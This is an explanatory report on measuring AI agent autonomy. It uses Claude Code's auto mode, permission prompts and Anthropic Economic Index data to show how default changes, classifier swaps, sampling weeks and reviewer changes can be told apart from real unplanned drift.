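# Telling deliberate product decisions from unplanned drift in data on AI autonomy

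## What autonomy data record and what counts as drift

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which it acts without human direction or oversight. Companies that sell AI products track it with autonomy indicators, which are numbers taken from usage data, such as how long the system works before it stops or how often people let it act without asking them first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's programming tool, Claude Code, works without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

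The doubling may have happened because somebody at Anthropic changed a setting, the model improved, its users became bolder, or different users arrived. Any of these could produce the same curve, but who or what is responsible would be quite different in each case.

### Agents, prompts and defaults

Claude Code is an agent, an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next message. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes someone asking Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the employer's system flags a hotel bill as too high, the model may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying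 again.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's February study used a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools for taking actions. The amount of "agent activity" in a dataset therefore depends partly on the researchers' definition.

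A model by itself only produces output. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the loop. Without one, Claude could read the receipt but not file it. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The turn duration is the time from start to end.

A permission prompt is a request for the user to allow one particular action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent goes ahead without asking. One such setting covers only file edits and common file commands inside the user's working folder. Another, "auto mode", has a second AI model review actions in the user's place, and a "bypass" mode drops nearly all checks.

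The default is the setting that applies when the user has chosen none. Defaults matter because most people keep them. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium and explained the change in a dialog box. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. The company added startup notices and a selector to show people that they could change the setting, but most kept the medium level, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In April it reversed the change. Raw settings data can also be misread, because Manual mode still has the configuration name "default" even though auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions.

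How much a developer can see depends on how people reach the model. Anthropic runs Claude Code, a first-party product, and can follow its sessions from start to finish. When other companies' software uses the model through the API, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but can't reliably join them into sessions, so it can't measure turn duration. For the February study, it instead had Claude rate the autonomy in nearly a million of these calls on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent that looks unsupervised in this data may have a person checking its work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

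Approvals can mislead in the opposite direction. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and in an experiment for the company only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. The exact figure deserves some caution because the testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for dropping the prompts. Even so, a log full of approvals can come from an agent that nobody is really supervising. If a user who approves everything turns the prompts off, the auto-approve rate jumps but the agent's real autonomy hardly changes.

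### Why autonomy belongs to a deployment

Anthropic's February study describes autonomy in actual use as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop to ask a question, the user may interrupt or turn off the prompts, and the product's design determines the default behavior. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, meaning a particular model in a particular product with particular users.

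Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate how much design alone can do. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed environment, give it one request (to explain what generative AI has done to the US economy since ChatGPT came out), and vary only the role of the user:

- An operator does the planning, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand.
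- A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and drafts but cannot seize the controls.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it hits a block, such as a login screen, or needs a signature on something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

These sketches are not measurements, but they illustrate that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Conversely, a program that runs all day in the background but can only operate a calculator has high autonomy and very little capability. Capability test scores are therefore a poor measure of autonomy. Feng and colleagues would instead test how little user help an agent needs to reach a given success rate.

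"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. Autonomy in that sense cannot drift, since it changes only when the design does. Anthropic's usage data concern how independently agents work in practice, which depends on both the people and the agents using the product. Drift is possible only because this independence can differ from what the designers intended.

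Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Delegation and Oversight*, connects them in an economic model. The provider sets an autonomy ceiling, q̄, which is the largest share of a task that the product lets a user hand over. The AI either declines or offers to continue, and the user then decides how much to delegate, up to the ceiling. Take the simple case in which each product attracts one type of user and that user finds delegation worthwhile. The expected share of work that she delegates is then

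q̄ × [1 − F(1 / (κ·I·x))]

where I is the richness of the interface, κ the general precision of the AI, and x the user's readiness, or what she gains from delegated work without errors. The AI's reliability varies from task to task, and F gives the probability that it falls below a given level. The bracket is thus the chance that the AI is reliable enough to accept the work. A better model raises κ, and a user who has learned to specify tasks well has a higher x. If either rises while q̄ and I stay put, the bracket grows (up to a maximum of 1), and users hand over more work under a ceiling that nobody has touched.

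That is theory, with no usage data behind it. In real products, a higher autonomy ceiling often comes with a richer interface. Caro-Burnett scored 35 AI products and configurations and found a correlation of 0.90 between interface richness and available autonomy among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. He selected the sample himself, scored it with help from ChatGPT, and compared different products rather than successive versions of one. Still, a typical release may well raise the ceiling and improve the controls on the same day, which would make their effects hard to separate. A product can also have a rich interface and a low ceiling, such as a hospital's claims-review system that has templates, logs and detailed permissions but still requires a person to approve each claim.

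### Seven explanations for a rise

When an indicator goes up, these explanations compete, and several may hold at once:

- The developer changed the measure, and behaviour stayed as it was.
- The developer made a product decision, such as a launch or a new default, that lets the system act more independently.
- The model improved and can get further before it fails or needs help.
- The mix of users or tasks changed, which moves the average even if every group behaves as before (a composition effect).
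- Individual users gained experience and came to hand over more.
- Outsiders built scaffolds that keep the model working for longer.
- Training or product tuning that aimed at some other goal raised autonomy along the way, without anyone intending it.

Anthropic suggested that its figure doubled because of growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Identifying a cause does not establish who intended the result. Product design can contribute even to an increase that seems to come from users' growing trust. For example, Anthropic documents that newer versions of Claude Code add an option to many permission prompts that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. When a user selects it, the auto-approve rate rises both because she chose the option and because someone designed it.

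### Five grades of intent

Intent is a matter of degree. Imagine a video service whose subscribers spend more and more hours watching without touching the remote control.

| Grade of intent | What happened at the video service |
|---|---|
| Announced | The company tells subscribers that the next episode will now start by itself. |
| Decided but unannounced | A product manager cuts the pause between episodes from fifteen seconds to five, and no release note mentions it. |
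| Side effect of optimising something else | Engineers tune the recommendations to reduce cancellations, and the system comes to favour long serials that people leave running. |
| Noticed and tolerated | An analyst reports that many televisions play on after their owners fall asleep, and the managers leave things as they are. |
| Unnoticed | On some televisions a fault suppresses the "are you still watching?" message, and nobody at the company knows. |

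The autoplay launch and the shortened pause are both deliberate product decisions, because someone at the company chose a change and either intended or plainly expected it to alter how independently the system runs. A change can meet this definition whether or not the company announces it. Anthropic's switch to auto mode is a clear example. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in that mode, and Anthropic said this would enable longer autonomous work. According to the documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which the company did not mention in its August post. Since a question ends a turn, the nudge should lengthen turns regardless of what happens to approvals.

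Unplanned drift is a lasting rise in real autonomy that no developer decided on. This excludes temporary spikes and apparent rises caused by a new way of counting. A rise caused by a side effect or an unnoticed fault counts as drift if it persists. A rise does not count just because outsiders cannot explain it, since the developer's internal records may contain the explanation.

Claude Code's problems in the spring of 2026 show why the distinction matters. Besides lowering the reasoning default, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The bug got past human and automated code review and several rounds of testing, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. In April the company also added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered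 the quality of the code. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, uneven decline from outside, although Anthropic could date all three changes to the day.

A single change can also pass from one grade to another, as when a company notices an unintended side effect and leaves it in place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example that concerns vocabulary, not autonomy. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. In November, after the release of GPT-5.1, staff measured a 175% rise in the use of "goblin", but it did not look especially alarming to them. They left the habit in place for some months, until it grew more conspicuous in GPT-5.4 and they traced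 it to the reward, which they removed.

### When a developer notices and does nothing

When a developer notices a rise in autonomy and leaves it alone, it is unclear whether that counts as a choice. Political scientists face a similar problem with what they call policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because circumstances change while its rules stay the same. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, describe such policies as "deliberately held in place". Their example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law, so anyone who wants it lower only has to block an update.

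An AI developer can make a deliberate choice by doing nothing. Suppose users approve actions more and more broadly while the permission settings stay the same. A company that profits from heavier use, knows about the trend and could add a check gets the result it wants without acting. If that counted as drift, every developer would have an excuse for the change and a reason to prefer inaction to an open decision.

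The opposing argument is that organisations can drift without intending to. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) agree that the most interesting cases involve intentional blocking, but they hold that drift does not require it. Policymakers may lack support for an update or have other priorities. Companies put off maintenance too. If one analyst has seen a trend on a dashboard, the company has hardly made a decision, and people can know that a number has risen without knowing why. OpenAI had its November figure months before it found the cause, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

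Users may also be driving the rise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This only slightly weakens the case for calling the rise Anthropic's choice, because the company was able to set aside the broadest rules in auto mode.

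An earlier working-paper version by Galvin and Hacker (2019) has a more useful test, which counts drift as deliberate only if policymakers consciously choose not to make the revision that would prevent it. Applied to AI products, this means a tolerated rise in autonomy starts as unplanned drift and becomes a decision once people with the power to change it know about it and leave it alone. The earlier part of the rise still counts as unplanned. Below, "tolerated drift" means a rise that follows this pattern.

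Claude Code's permission rules are a nearly complete example. Users widened them for some time, and no published source shows that Anthropic planned this. In August, Anthropic justified the new default by citing the growth of these rules and the 25% of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode. Any further rise in unprompted action from that point follows from an announced decision. The period between when someone with authority over the permission settings first understood the trend and the August announcement is harder to classify, and usage logs don't record when it began.

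## When the measure changes and the behaviour does not

Whether anyone intended a rise in autonomy matters only if autonomy actually rose. An indicator can also go up because a company changed how it counts, or happened to count in an unusual week, even though people and agents behaved as before. The best-documented example comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for and how much of the work they hand over to it.

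For Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the Index sorts conversations into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also wants a task done but comes back with corrections. Anthropic counts both as automation. The other three types count as augmentation: learning (asking for an explanation), task iteration (working on something together) and validation (asking Claude to check the user's work). Claude is also the classifier, the model that reads each conversation and picks its type, and it leaves 3 or 4% unsorted.

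### The rise and fall of the directive share

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of directive conversations rose from 27% in the first report's data, from December 2024 and January 2025, to 39% by August 2025. Automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. They suggested that models had become better at getting things right on the first attempt, so people needed fewer follow-ups. Users might also have gained the confidence to delegate whole tasks through experience, or the user base might have changed.

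Three months later the share had fallen back to 32%. This time *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) pointed to new product features. Claude could now create files, remember earlier conversations and use "Skills" that adapt it to a particular workflow, and these may have led people to work with it more collaboratively. Anthropic said the underlying trend was still toward automation, but that the August spike had "overstated how quickly it was materializing".

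*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, with small gains in learning and validation. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the full document, puts automation at 44%, with directive shares of 38.1% for newer accounts and 29.4% for those at least six months old. Feedback loops made up about 12% of conversations in both groups, and subtracting that from 44% leaves an overall directive share of roughly 32%. Weighting the two groups to match the overall share of work conversations gives about 34%. By either estimate, the directive share had changed little since November.

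| Data from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 32–34% (estimate) | 44% | 53% |

Anthropic's explanations fit the individual readings better than the series as a whole. Capability and learning by doing can explain the rise but not the fall, since models did not get worse between August and November and users presumably did not forget what they had learned. New features could explain the fall, though Anthropic offered them only as a possibility.

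The table also contains a clue that the classifier affects the results. Subtracting the directive share from all automation gives the share of feedback loops, which was about 14% in January 2025, 10% in August and 13% in November. The fall of about 4 points between January and August matches a third of the 12-point rise in directive conversations. The two categories differ only in how much back-and-forth they involve, and what counts as "minimal" is a judgement. A classifier that draws the line slightly differently will move conversations from one category to the other, even if nobody has changed how they use Claude.

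### One set of conversations, two classifiers

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to label the data for its second report, from early 2025, and the newer Sonnet 4 to label the August data. To see how much the change of model mattered, Appel and colleagues had Sonnet 3.7 label the August conversations as well. Sonnet 4 classed 49% of these same conversations as automated, and Sonnet 3.7 classed 45%.

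The gap comes from the mistakes that classifiers make. Let p be the true share of automated conversations, s the chance that the classifier recognises one, and f the chance that it wrongly counts some other conversation as automated. The share it reports is then

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the behaviour occurs in 45% of cases. A classifier that detects 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 8% of the rest reports 44.9%. Another that detects 94% and wrongly flags 12% reports 48.9%. The second isn't obviously better or worse, but replacing the first with it adds four points to the chart.

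Automation appeared to rise by eight points, from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August. The change of classifier could explain four of those points, which leaves a rise from 41% to 45% for other causes to explain.

That calculation assumes that Sonnet 3.7 would also have classed 41% of the January conversations as automated. Appel and colleagues named it as the classifier for their second report but not for their first, so the classifier may also have changed between those two reports, with an unknown effect. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's instructions and the sampling method stayed the same. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, and the unrounded figures could put the known swap's share of the rise anywhere between 38% and 62%.

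Some of the rise was probably real. Appel and colleagues reported that directive conversations still increased significantly when Sonnet 3.7 did the labelling. They also found the shift in a wide range of occupational categories, and concluded that people were using Claude differently. The breadth of the shift is good evidence against a change in the mix of tasks. It is weaker evidence against a change in the measure, because a new classifier relabels every category at once, and only the re-run with Sonnet 3.7 addresses that possibility.

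Anthropic changed the classifier again for the November data, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It noted that such changes had previously had effects that "tend to be modest", but a modest effect might be as large as four points, which is the entire fall in automation between August and November. If Sonnet 4.5 gives a figure c points higher than Sonnet 4 on the same conversations, the real change was −4 − c points. Automation did not change if c is −4, and it fell by eight points if c is +4. The seven-point drop in directive conversations is harder to attribute to the classifier, although that share can also change when conversations move from the directive category to feedback loops.

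Measured automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% to 44% over the thirteen months of the series. That rise is smaller than the gap between two classifiers' results on the same conversations, so the series is weak evidence of any real increase.

### How to repair a broken series

The cleanest fix is to relabel all the old conversations with the new classifier. Every point in the series then comes from the same classifier, so any errors it makes apply to the whole series. This requires the company to have kept the conversations. Anthropic handles its data under privacy and retention policies, and any company that deletes old chats will eventually be unable to relabel them.

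Running both classifiers on one period takes less work than relabelling all the data with one classifier. The analyst then compares only dates labelled by the same classifier and adds up the changes. Sonnet 3.7's labels for August can be compared with its labels for early 2025, and Sonnet 4's labels for August could be compared with November if Sonnet 4 had labelled the November conversations too. If any overlap is missing, the changes can't be added up across the full period. The analyst should also compute the gap between the classifiers separately for each kind of task. Two classifiers may agree about translation but disagree about coding, and a single correction would then be wrong once the share of coding changed.

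Neither method can establish which classifier is right. To do that, people have to label a sample by hand so that the analyst can estimate s and f directly. Anthropic did something like this for the new measures in its January 2026 report, comparing the classifiers with a human researcher on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback. It wanted what it calls directional accuracy, and cautioned against treating any of the measures as exact. It also found that the score for the AI's autonomy improved substantially when Claude reasoned before answering. A change in the classifier's instructions can therefore break a series as easily as a change of model.

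Outsiders can't rerun the labels, but they can look for signs that a change in the data came from a new classifier. The change should appear suddenly on the date of the switch, in every group of users at once, and should not appear in quantities measured without a classifier. For instance, if people really hand over more whole tasks, they should send fewer messages per conversation. If the share of conversations labelled directive jumps while message counts stay flat, the cause is probably the labelling. This check fails when a company switches classifiers on the day it launches a new model, because behaviour may also change that day.

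### An unusual week in February

Before June 2026, each reading in the Index came from about a week of use. The November 2025 and February 2026 samples each contained a million Claude.ai conversations, enough to reduce the random error in a percentage to about a tenth of a point. But a sample from one week can't show how much use varies from week to week, however large it is.

The February sample ran from the 5th to the 12th. Coursework made up 12% of conversations, down from 19% in November, partly because many students were on holiday. Anthropic reported in a footnote that coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points where term was in session. That same week, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements, which attracted many first-time users, and released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Newer accounts have a higher directive share, so every ten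 extra newcomers per hundred conversations would add almost a point to the overall directive share. A television advertisement can therefore raise an autonomy indicator even if no existing user delegates more. The season may also have affected the August 2025 reading, but the table has no other August to compare it with.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) replaced weekly samples with continuous daily ones. In the daily data, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Sampling a full week averages out the weekend effect, but not the effects of tax season or school holidays.

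Daily sampling solves this problem, but its figures are not fully comparable with those from the old method. In the same report, Anthropic also began grouping ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for longer agentic tasks. A directive share for this combined group would cover a different set of activities from the 39% figure of August 2025.

### Counting calls instead of sessions

The Index also covers traffic through Anthropic's API. Anthropic can't join these requests into sessions, so each record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude Code splits a piece of programming work into many small calls, and the Index labels each one as a separate task.

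If people send 90 translation jobs that take one call each and 10 coding jobs that take 50 calls each, coding makes up 10% of the jobs but 85% of the recorded calls. If an update then makes the agent read files in smaller portions, so that each coding job takes 100 calls, coding rises to 92% of the recorded calls, even though people are asking for the same work.

An average can also change when behaviour does not. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents scored autonomy for each call, which gives sessions with more calls more weight. Suppose half of all sessions make 2 calls each, which Claude rates 3 out of 10 for autonomy, and the other half make 18 calls each, rated 7. The average is 5 per session but 6.6 per call. If the longer sessions start to need 38 calls for the same work, the average per call rises to 6.8 while the average per session stays at 5. A developer that can see whole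 sessions should publish both figures.

Splitting sessions can also push an indicator down. In February 2026, when Claude Code had grown to a large part of the sample, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributed this to a shift in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, because a record from the middle of a session may look like one step in a collaboration even if the human gave a single instruction at the start and left. Businesses may also have started using the API differently, and the overall shares aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

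### Handing over a task without handing over decisions

Even a perfectly consistent automation share would not measure autonomy. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is fully automated because the user hands over the task and takes back the result, but Claude has few decisions to make along the way. Anthropic therefore added a separate autonomy score, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), meant to capture how much decision-making the user delegates. In the June 2026 data, translations and calculations had some of the lowest scores, while apps, games and presentations had some of the highest.

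The two indicators can point in opposite directions. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations, yet Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Between November and February, the automated share on Claude.ai fell from 45% to 44% while the average autonomy score rose from 3.38 to 3.41, according to Business Data Solutions. With a million conversations, a rise that small is statistically significant, but it amounts to two or three conversations in every hundred moving up one grade. Anthropic listed the rise among the signs that tasks on Claude.ai were becoming simpler.

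Appel and colleagues described the rise in the directive share from 27% to 39% by writing, "Users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy." The rise alone can't support that claim, because an increase in people asking for translations would also raise the share. Other indicators of autonomy also measure more than autonomy. Turn duration, for example, depends on how fast a model works as well as on how independently it acts.

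### When the reviewers change

Measurement can also hide a real change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. The paper is about Zara's reliability rather than its autonomy, but anyone who tracks a deployed agent by having people or models score its sessions faces the same difficulty.

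Between March and August 2026, human reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as pauses, pacing and whether the sound matched the picture, and Zhang and Esposito combined these scores into one index. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. Judged by that average alone, five months of engineering would seem to have achieved nothing.

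In late May, however, a second reviewer had joined the first. On the same batches, the second reviewer scored the agent 0.79 standard deviations lower. Zhang and Esposito model a batch's average as the agent's true state, plus each reviewer's severity multiplied by the share of the batch they scored, plus noise. The second reviewer scored 43% of the recordings in the 10 August batch, which lowered its average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. As a result, the raw average had risen by only 0.13 since early May, although the agent had improved by 0.48. Over the whole period, the corrected index rose by 0.53.

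Zhang and Esposito could make this correction because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. If one had replaced the other, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from the new reviewer or from a worse agent. The first reviewer had also scored every batch, and her scores alone show the improvement. Data that did not depend on the reviewers also show it, since applicants' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Both reviewers may still have grown more lenient together, which nobody could detect from their scores.

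A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the new reviewer was far harsher than his colleague about pauses, close to her on the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures. The recordings were not entirely reliable either. When an applicant reconnected during an interview, a fault could start a second recording that overwrote the first, and a reviewer might well have blamed the agent for the result. Zhang and Esposito extend their advice to AI judges, since a new version of a judging model is in effect a new reviewer. By that standard, Anthropic changed reviewers when it moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

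The firm's records list three releases that changed the agent's behaviour in production, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. In the index corrected for the reviewers, the largest jump was 0.34 standard deviations. It came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the first release and more than six weeks before the second. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after roughly five weeks without evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as the one from its biggest release had happened. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks, because it rests on a few sudden steps.

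They could not determine what caused the jump in May. Somebody at the firm may have changed a setting or a prompt that the release records don't cover. The company that supplied the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. Or different people may have been applying, since software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The first would be a decision at the firm, the second a decision at its supplier, and the third a change in the applicants while the agent stayed the same. Any of them would look like drift to someone who has only the list of releases.

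## Product launches and changed defaults

When a company changes a product on a known date, anyone with usage data from before and after can look for the effect, but it is hard to estimate what usage would have been without the change. Claude Code's auto mode is a good test case because Anthropic introduced it in two steps. It was opt-in from March 2026, and in August it became the default for many new sessions.

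### From option to default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The default settings at the time required approval for every file write and shell command. Users had to start the program with a special flag and then select auto mode with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic later removed the need for the flag. According to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), the mode reached the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Foundry in the first week of June. It became generally available on 10 July.

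On 7 August Anthropic announced the new default for the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on 14 August that it had taken effect. It did not reach everyone on those plans:

- Users who had saved a different starting mode kept it, although some saw a one-time prompt offering to change it.
- Teams whose administrator had fixed a starting mode saw no change.
- People with older versions of Claude Code stayed in Manual mode, as Anthropic's documentation explains, and so did sessions running a model that auto mode does not support.

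Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to change their default within a month, but according to its release notes, it extended the new default to interactive sessions on outside cloud providers on 25 September and to every plan on 28 September. For six weeks, only some customers had the new default. Few groups have been without it since late September. One is organisations that use Claude Code under a special configuration for American health-privacy law, where sessions still start in Manual mode.

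Outsiders need more than the release notes to reconstruct this history. The notes for 14 August list support for GitLab links and a memory limit for shell commands, but not the new default, which Anthropic had announced on its blog.

### The same rate, recording something else

Before 14 August, a session without permission prompts usually meant that somebody had chosen to turn them off. Anthropic's February study noted that, because the default required people to approve each action, some of the rise in auto-approval among longer-standing users could come from their configuring the product to their preferences. On the changed plans, a session without prompts now often means that the user kept the default. The auto-approve rate therefore shifted from measuring mostly users' choices to measuring largely a default, so a chart that runs through August combines two different quantities.

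Turning auto mode on in June showed that a user wanted fewer interruptions. With auto mode on by default in September, the informative choice is turning it off, which shows that the user wants more control. A developer could keep the series interpretable by separating sessions that start in auto mode by default, sessions that start there because of a saved setting, and sessions in which the user leaves the mode.

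The rate also doesn't capture changes in how closely the agent's actions are checked. If a user in bypass mode accepts the offer to switch to auto mode, the classifier model starts reviewing the agent's actions. The agent then has less freedom, but the session counts as running without manual approval in either mode. For a user who actually read each approval prompt, switching to auto mode removes a human check.

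Auto mode also changed what the approval rate measures. Users approved 93% of permission prompts in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% by August. People may have grown less careful, but the two figures also cover different sets of prompts, because users who switched to auto mode in between no longer saw most prompts.

### Nine times longer, a quarter more code

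In *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) wrote that Claude goes about nine times as long without being interrupted in auto mode as it did under the old default. The figure covers all use of Claude Code. The post appeared on 7 August, a week before the default changed, so the auto mode sessions behind the figure must have come mainly from people who had opted in, or whose employers had opted in for them. Vorwerck does not describe the method or define an interruption.

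If permission prompts count as interruptions, removing them could greatly increase the average time an agent works per interruption, even if its work doesn't change. In a hypothetical 90-minute session with 18 interruptions, 16 of them permission prompts, the agent works for an average of 5 minutes per interruption. Without the prompts, 2 interruptions remain and the average rises ninefold to 45 minutes, although the agent does the same work in the same order. Users approve nearly every prompt, so most of the removed pauses would not have changed what the agent did.

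Self-selection could account for some of the rest. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pieces of finished work in the morning. People who want to run agents overnight have more reason to choose auto mode. Comparing each person's auto and manual sessions would not remove the problem. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for much of his work but switches to checking each action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure, so his auto and manual sessions differ in task as well as mode.

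Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). This figure too compares people who chose the mode, or whose employers did, with others, and the difference could arise even if auto mode had no effect. Suppose keen users ship 10 pull requests a month and everyone else ships 6, whatever mode they use. If 75% of adopters and 30% of non-adopters are keen, adopters average 9 pull requests and non-adopters average 7.2, a difference of 25%.

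Adoption figures have a related weakness, because some people would have found another way to avoid the prompts. The Nuro engineer had begun building a tool that sent each action to a small model and automatically approved the routine 90%, but he shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode. At Gusto, fatigue with the prompts was pushing engineers toward bypass mode. Auto mode sessions from these engineers count toward adoption, but an estimate of how much unprompted work the launch added should exclude them.

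### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series compares an indicator after a dated change with a continuation of its earlier trend. The analyst needs regular readings from well before the date, and fits

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

where Y(t) is the indicator in week t, T is the first week of the new default, and D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, and b is the weekly rise before the change. The jump at the change is c, and d is the amount by which the weekly rise speeds up or slows down afterwards. After k further weeks, the estimated effect is c + d·k.

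In an invented example, the share of sessions without per-action approval rises by one point a week over ten weeks, from 26% to 35%. In week 11, the default changes and the share jumps to 72%. It then rises by two points a week, reaching 80% in week 15.

1. Fit the first ten weeks, which gives a = 25 and b = 1.
2. Extend that line. It reaches 36% in week 11 and 40% in week 15.
3. Subtract it from the actual readings. The jump c is 72 − 36, or 36 points, and the extra weekly rise d is 1 point.
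4. Add them up for week 15, four weeks after the jump. The effect is 36 + 4 × 1, or 40 points.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have produced an estimate of 45 points (80 − 35) for the new default's effect, including five points that came from the existing trend.

The shape of the curve helps distinguish a launch from a new default. An optional feature spreads as people hear about it, so it mostly changes the slope. A new default should produce a jump, though in this case a slightly spread out one, because it applied only to new sessions on recent versions of the program.

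The method works only if the old trend is a good guide to what would have happened next. Anthropic's decisions to widen access in June and July had already shaped auto mode's trend before August. Anthropic's announcement on 7 August may also have led people to switch early, and on the same day it stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier, so an analyst should leave that week out of the fit. A straight line is also a poor long-range forecast for a percentage, which cannot rise past 100. Because each week's reading resembles the last, ten weeks contain less information than ten independent readings would, so ordinary error margins are too narrow.

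The method's biggest weakness is that its estimate of the new default's effect includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. If a much better model had come out on 14 August, part of the 40 points would be due to that model.

### Subtracting the plans that did not change

Difference-in-differences deals with shared events by using a comparison group, here the customers whose default stayed the same. The analyst measures the change in each group and subtracts one from the other:

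effect = (changed plans after − changed plans before) − (unchanged plans after − unchanged plans before)

In the invented example, suppose the share of sessions without per-action approval rises from 35% to 80% on the changed plans and from 30% to 38% on the unchanged ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plans | 35% | 80% | 45 points |
| Unchanged plans | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
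| Estimated effect of the default | | | 37 points |

The estimate is 45 minus 8, or 37 points. This is three points lower than the time-series estimate, because the unchanged plans rose by 8 points while the old trend on the changed plans predicted a rise of only 5. Something seems to have sped up adoption on all plans, which can be detected only with the comparison group.

With many plans and weeks, analysts usually fit one equation:

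Y(g,t) = plan effect(g) + week effect(t) + δ·D(g,t) + error

The plan effect accounts for lasting differences between plans, and the week effect accounts for changes that affect all plans equally. D is 1 for a plan in the weeks when it has the new default, and δ is the estimated effect of that default.

The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new default the changed plans would have risen by as many percentage points as the unchanged plans did. Nobody can observe this directly. If both groups would instead have grown by the same proportion, the changed plans would have gone from 35% to about 44%, and the estimate would fall to just under 36 points. Assuming equal proportions rather than equal points makes little difference here, but it matters more when the groups start far apart.

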